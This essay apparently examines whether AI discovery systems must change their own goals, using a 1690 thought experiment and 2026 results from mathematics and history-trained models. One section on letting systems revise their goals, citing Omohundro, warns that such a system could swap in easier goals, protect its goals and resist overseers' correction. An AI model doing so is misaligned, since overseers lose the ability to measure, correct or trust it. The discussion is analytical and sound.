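A field's aims can change just because some scientists train more successors than others. Suppose 90 physicists want mechanisms and 10 want predictions. In each generation, those who want mechanisms train one successor each, while those who want predictions get more impressive results and so attract and train three each. If all the successors keep their teachers' aims, there are 90 of each after two generations. Similarly, a laboratory could run many AI systems with different fixed goals and give more computing time to those whose results proved useful. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, makes a similar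 recommendation for human science, that funders reserve part of their budget for work that challenges the dominant framework.

A single system can also apply new standards without getting a new objective. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and usually train it further to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. If a user asks the model to assess Newton's theory as Huygens would and then as Feynman would, it can apply two opposite standards to serve that one request, and its training objective does not change.

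### An automated discovery system in 1690

Imagine that someone in 1690 builds a system to find the laws of planetary motion. It generates theories, discards those without a contact mechanism, and ranks the rest by how well they predict observations it hasn't used. The errors in this table are invented and given in minutes of arc.

| Theory | Contact mechanism? | Error for the planets | Error for a withheld comet |
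|---|---|---|---|
| Vortices carry the planets | Yes | 10 | 600 |
| Inverse-square attraction | No | 2 | 3 |
| The same law, attributed to an unspecified fluid | In name only | 2 | 3 |
| Twenty circles for each planet | No | 1 | No prediction |

The system discards the inverse-square law before comparing it with any observations. It keeps the vortices, although they poorly explain the motions of comets, some of which orbit the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets.

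The third theory is a loophole. It adds a fluid that pushes exactly as hard as the law requires and gives the fluid no other properties. If the filter checks only whether a theory includes a mechanism, a system that tries enough variations will probably find this one. People would then have Newton's law with a useless fluid attached, and could drop the fluid later. So even a strict filter may not prevent a discovery, although loopholes are not a reliable way around it.

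### Three remedies

People could change the filter themselves. To do this well, they need to know what they lose by using it, so the system should record the theories it discards and test a sample of them. Someone who saw the second row of the table could let such theories through for further work without believing that bodies attract one another across empty space.

This remedy leaves people in charge of standards, as several recent writers expect or want. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, thinks a scientist's role can shrink largely to defining the research objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, give people a larger role. They think AI is very good at exploring the "adjacent possible" (the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for what lies within reach of existing knowledge), while people reframe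 problems and decide which results matter.

The main risk is that the system's overseers share its mistake. Huygens might have read the list of discarded theories and still kept the filter that rejected them. A system that tests millions of theories also has to summarise them for its overseers, so they may never see the theory that should have changed their minds.

In the second remedy, the system keeps its goal of predicting well but revises the filter that favours theories with a mechanism. Suppose it spends a tenth of its effort on theories that fail the filter. Of 900 theories with a mechanism, 6 predict the withheld observations to within 5 minutes of arc, and of 100 without one, 8 do. With these invented figures, the success rates are 0.7 and 8 per cent, so the system has a good reason to relax the filter. Laudan's normative naturalism recommends this kind of learning.

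This works only if the system has no access to the withheld observations and if "predicting well" doesn't itself depend on the filter. The goal also has to be broad enough. The network that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted orbits very accurately but had not learned Newton's law of force. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on that experiment, compares this with Kepler, who described the planets' paths but never found a satisfying reason for them. A system that only has to predict planets could stop at such a description, but a single law becomes much more attractive if the system must also predict comets, tides and falling stones.

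The designers might also have made the mechanism part of the goal. If Huygens had asked the system for the best mechanical explanation of gravity, it would rate a theory without a mechanism as worthless, however well the theory predicted. The system would have no reason to relax the requirement, so someone would have to change the goal.

The third remedy is to let the system revise its own goals, but it needs some basis for choosing new ones. If it chooses a new goal because that goal serves the old one better, it has only changed its means, as in the second remedy. If it follows a rule for judging goals, such as Laudan's rule against pursuing the unattainable, that rule acts as a fixed goal. People sometimes change what they want through experience or conversation, without following any rule, and perhaps a machine could too. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that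 a system pursuing a goal will usually try to protect it, because a change of goal counts as a loss by the system's present standards. Designers would therefore probably have to build in goal revision deliberately.

Letting a system revise its goals is also the riskiest remedy. A system that may drop any goal it can't reach can always choose an easier one. Its overseers can then no longer measure its success by the goal they gave it. A capable system may also resist correction if its new goal conflicts with theirs.

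The third remedy has an advantage over the others when the goal includes a bad aim and nobody in charge sees the problem. Even then, people could get much of the benefit by asking for more information. A system told to find a mechanical explanation could report that none of its mechanical theories fits the comet but a theory without a mechanism does. It could do this without changing its goal, as long as somebody had asked it to report such findings.

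### Telling a better standard from a gamed one

Suppose the system of 1690 replaces its filter with the standard that a theory's quantities must predict their own future values. This seems sensible, since a planet's position and speed today should determine its position tomorrow. Modern researchers call this standard closure and use it when trying to describe a complicated system with fewer quantities.

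*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes how easily a worthless theory can pass the closure test, which checks whether a description predicts its own future. The paper reports results for 129 chaotic systems, using a description that replaces every state with zero. This description contains no information about the system, but it predicts its own future perfectly because zero always follows zero. It passed in 124 cases and failed in the other 5 only because of a numerical problem.

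The experimenters then added a second test, which checked whether a description preserves measurable quantities they had chosen in advance. The empty description failed this test in all 129 cases. In a separate set of constructed examples, 47 of 72 worthless descriptions passed when closure was the only test. With both tests, none of the 72 passed and all 24 good ones did. But when the program had to work out the good descriptions from data, only 17 of 24 passed, so the stricter procedure can also reject useful work.

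An overseer in 1690 could similarly apply the new standard to some theories they know to be worthless and some they trust, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies, before looking at which theories it favours. They could then test the favoured theories on something the system had not expected to matter, such as Jean Richer's 1672 finding that a pendulum clock runs slow near the equator. The inverse-square law helps explain this finding, but a theory that turns everything into zeros does not.

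But a test must do more than catch worthless theories. In another experiment from the same paper, researchers tried to identify what individual features inside a language model stand for. Their usual test rejected all 16 meaningless features they tried. However, when they removed the features that had passed, the effects supported the proposed meaning in only 45 per cent of the cases they could evaluate, against 0.5 per cent for similar control features. The usual test was informative, but an overseer who relied on it alone would have accepted many unsupported claims.

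The second test should also be independent of the system. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that AI agents that propose a result and those that check it are likely to share blind spots if they come from the same model. A measurement by someone else, such as Richer's, doesn't have this problem.

Overseers can use such tests only if they accept something that counts in a theory's favor under both the old and the new standard. Someone who insisted that a theory must above all name a contact mechanism would count the inverse-square law as a failure and the idle fluid as a success. In the second remedy, the fixed goal of predicting well provides this common ground, but there may be none if the system also changes its goal.

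### What AI systems achieved in 2026

In 2026 AI systems produced new mathematics by standards that people had set. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. The best score at that part's launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the problems.

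Another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Erdős wanted to know how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side and have sides one unit long, so five of the six pairs are one unit apart. He conjectured that for large n, the maximum number of such pairs grows barely faster than n. Jeannot reports that the model found a family of counterexamples using methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

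In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

AI systems did less well where no program could check the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with another company's model on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. But the agents failed by existing standards of good research, so the study gives no reason to think they needed new standards.

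Mathematics is a weak test of whether a system can cope with changing standards, because a proof checker applies the same standard throughout. The system can try anything, and the checker determines whether it worked. Even overturning an old belief, as with Erdős's conjecture, doesn't require changing what counts as a proof.

Mathematicians sometimes change their standards, and a proof checker can't settle whether they should. Lakatos described an example in *Proofs and Refutations*. Euler had found that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a square picture frame with mitred corners, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians could refuse to call the frame a polyhedron, or restrict the formula to solids without holes. Once they had chosen the definitions, they could check a proof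 of either version with the proof checker Lean, but they would have to decide for themselves which definition was more useful.

### The 1905 test

Jeannot proposes a harder test, which is to give an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and see whether it can discover special relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could independently find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

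The test won't work on an ordinary language model, because its training data includes Einstein's papers and thousands of explanations of them. Nobody can check whether a model told to ignore this material has done so, so researchers would have to train a new model entirely on text that predates the papers.

They would also have to be careful about what they ask. Asking how the laws of electricity could be the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity would already give away one of Einstein's two principles. It would be fairer to ask for the most serious faults in current physics and proposed remedies.

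Judging the answer is also difficult. A system could copy Lorentz's equations from its training text, so to succeed it would have to draw Einstein's conclusions about time and the ether as well. If it produced 1,000 theories and the judges picked the one most like Einstein's, they would be using their own knowledge of the answer. The system should therefore have to pick its own best theory.

The judges should also test the system on puzzles that didn't require a revolution. Around 1900, physicists didn't know where radium got the energy it gave off, and some wondered whether energy was conserved. A system that rejected a basic principle whenever it met a puzzle might correctly revise the concept of time but wrongly abandon conservation of energy to explain radium.

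### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained language models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English published before 1931. It mentions Hassabis's question but doesn't report an attempt to answer it. Both theories of relativity were published before 1931, so a test of Talkie would have to use a later discovery, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

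Levine and colleagues came closest to a discovery test when they checked whether Talkie could learn to program. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 attempts at each new task. It solved only tasks that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, it saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations. They also found that models of this kind slowly improve at programming as they get larger.

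Another model, TypewriterLM, comes closer to what Hassabis had in mind. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, so its training text should cover special relativity but not general relativity. They asked it and other historical models about events before and after each model's cut-off date. They also gave the models multiple-choice science questions from school tests, where guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

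| Model | Last year of text | Easier science questions answered correctly | Earlier events recalled | Later events it seemed to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

For earlier events, a model had to give the correct year and some real information. For later events, correct information counted even if the year was wrong. The science scores are for the models before they were trained to follow instructions.

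GPT-1900 is the only model in the table whose training text ends before Einstein's 1905 paper, and it does only moderately better than guessing on easy school science questions. If it failed to discover relativity, that would provide very little evidence about whether AI systems need to change their goals.

Knowledge from after the cut-off date had also leaked into the text. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's mistakes to library records that date a journal by its first volume, which let in much later volumes. One of these contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The low figures for later events are also weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because these models recall little about earlier events either.

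Even a small amount of later text in the training data could ruin the relativity test. If only 0.001 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text came from after 1913, that would be 540,000 tokens, enough for several books on relativity. Modern ideas can also enter during later training. Talkie's developers used a current AI model to judge its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists common in modern chatbots' answers.

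Researchers often check a model's cut-off date by measuring how low a probability it assigns to descriptions of later events. This is weak evidence on its own. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, reports that the probability also falls for events after 1840 in models trained on other old texts, including one whose training collection contained the test work.

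Other researchers avoid the problem by using recent cut-off dates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested models on results in materials science and genomics that appeared after the models' training data ended. An answer counted as a discovery if it matched the later result exactly. The experimenters also varied how many facts occurred only once in the training data, and found that the number of such facts strongly affected how much the models discovered. An old statistical method similarly uses items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 butterflies in a collection are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20 per cent.

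*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes research questions from papers up to a certain date, then scores them by what the field did in the next five years. This rewards a system for anticipating its field and can't be used to recognise a good question that the field ignores, so Copernicus's first sketch of a moving Earth would have scored close to zero.

### What passing the test would show

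Suppose a future model with no leaks in its training data discovers relativity. Its developers would have trained it towards a fixed objective, and people would have given it the task. The developers would then know that a system can make this discovery without changing its own goal.

They could not conclude that the same is true of every great discovery. Einstein doesn't seem to have had a new aim, so relativity is a fairly easy case. A test based on Kepler would be more informative. Researchers could give a system Tycho's observations and the standards of most astronomers in 1600, and see whether it stops at the model accurate to 2 minutes of arc or keeps looking for a real orbit with a physical cause.

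The best evidence for the argument from history would come from building two systems that differ only in whether they can change their own goals, and giving both the same problems many times. If only the system that can change its goals made certain discoveries, that would be a good reason to think that goal revision matters. None of the experiments with historical models includes this comparison.

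### Can a system leave its framework?

Jeannot doubts that current language models could pass the 1905 test, because they recombine what they have learned, while Einstein had to abandon part of what he had learned. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related argument in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He thought developers were producing systems like excellent students, who answer questions with known answers. He argued that a breakthrough needs someone who asks a new question and is willing to suspect that everyone else is wrong. He wanted tests of whether a system can challenge what it learned in training.

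The mathematical results of 2026 partly answer Wolf's argument. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture overturned a decades-old expectation by combining methods from different fields. Recombination can evidently achieve more than the word suggests. But Erdős had asked the question, so Wolf's main point about asking new questions still stands.

"Framework" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean a system's training objective or a theory such as Newtonian physics. Developers optimise a model to predict text or to get correct answers, and neither objective requires time to be the same for everyone. The model may have learned that assumption from books, as Einstein did. The assumption may be very hard to change, but the obstacle is then what the model has learned, and a different goal wouldn't necessarily remove it.

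Mabrok calls this obstacle the bootstrap paradox. He thinks science has settled into frameworks that are good but not the best possible, and AI systems learn from the texts it produced. But he gives five reasons for hope. These texts also record ideas that scientists abandoned and failures that indicate where current theories are weak. AI systems have no careers or reputations to protect. They can manipulate mathematical structures without being attached to a particular interpretation. And people could ask them to develop physics from a different starting point, such as Leibniz's view that space is only a set of relations between things.

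His best example of a useful abandoned idea comes from human research. Engineers usually calculate a wing's lift with a condition that applies to wings with one sharp rear edge. Haithem Taha and his colleagues derived lift in a more general way from a principle that the physicist Heinrich Hertz published in the nineteenth century. Taha saw the connection after years of reading the history of mechanics. An AI system could search for such connections much faster and would not need a new goal to do so.

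Some of Mabrok's other reasons are weaker, because models learn people's biases along with their knowledge, and training them to give answers that people approve of may add a pressure similar to that of a career. He also warns that AI could make science's current frameworks so productive that nobody wants to look for alternatives, which would trap science more deeply in them.

In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the most capable systems would have to keep producing things that are both new and learnable for an observer. The games of a Go program that is still improving meet both conditions for a player who studies them. If she has studied the games up to Monday, she will predict Friday's games less well than Wednesday's, so the games are new. If she then studies the games up to Thursday,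 she will predict Friday's better than before, so they are learnable. Random moves would not be learnable, because studying them wouldn't improve her predictions.

This is not necessarily an argument for goal revision, because their definition allows a system to be open-ended while its goal stays fixed. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which always had the goal of winning at Go. Sheth and colleagues replied in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that systems which keep producing unpredictable things are also hard to control. Their concern applies to the second remedy as well as the third.

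By contrast, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals in the world. It would generate theories to explain observations and estimate how probable each one is. It would then answer questions by taking all the theories into account, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

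To estimate the probabilities, the system would use Bayes' rule:

probability of a theory, given the data ∝ initial probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

Simpler theories would start with a higher probability, which might, for instance, halve with each extra bit needed to state the theory. Suppose the theory with the idle fluid of 1690 takes 10 more bits to state than the bare inverse-square law, and both fit the observations equally well. The bare law would then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable. The system would prefer Newton's law without ever having had a filter against it, and without changing any goal.

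A system like this could still inherit a standard from its designers through the language in which it states theories. If that language had only the mechanical terms that Huygens allowed, an attraction across empty space might be impossible to express, or might need such a long description that its initial probability would be almost zero. People would have to notice this and extend the language, or let the system invent new terms and keep those that helped it predict.
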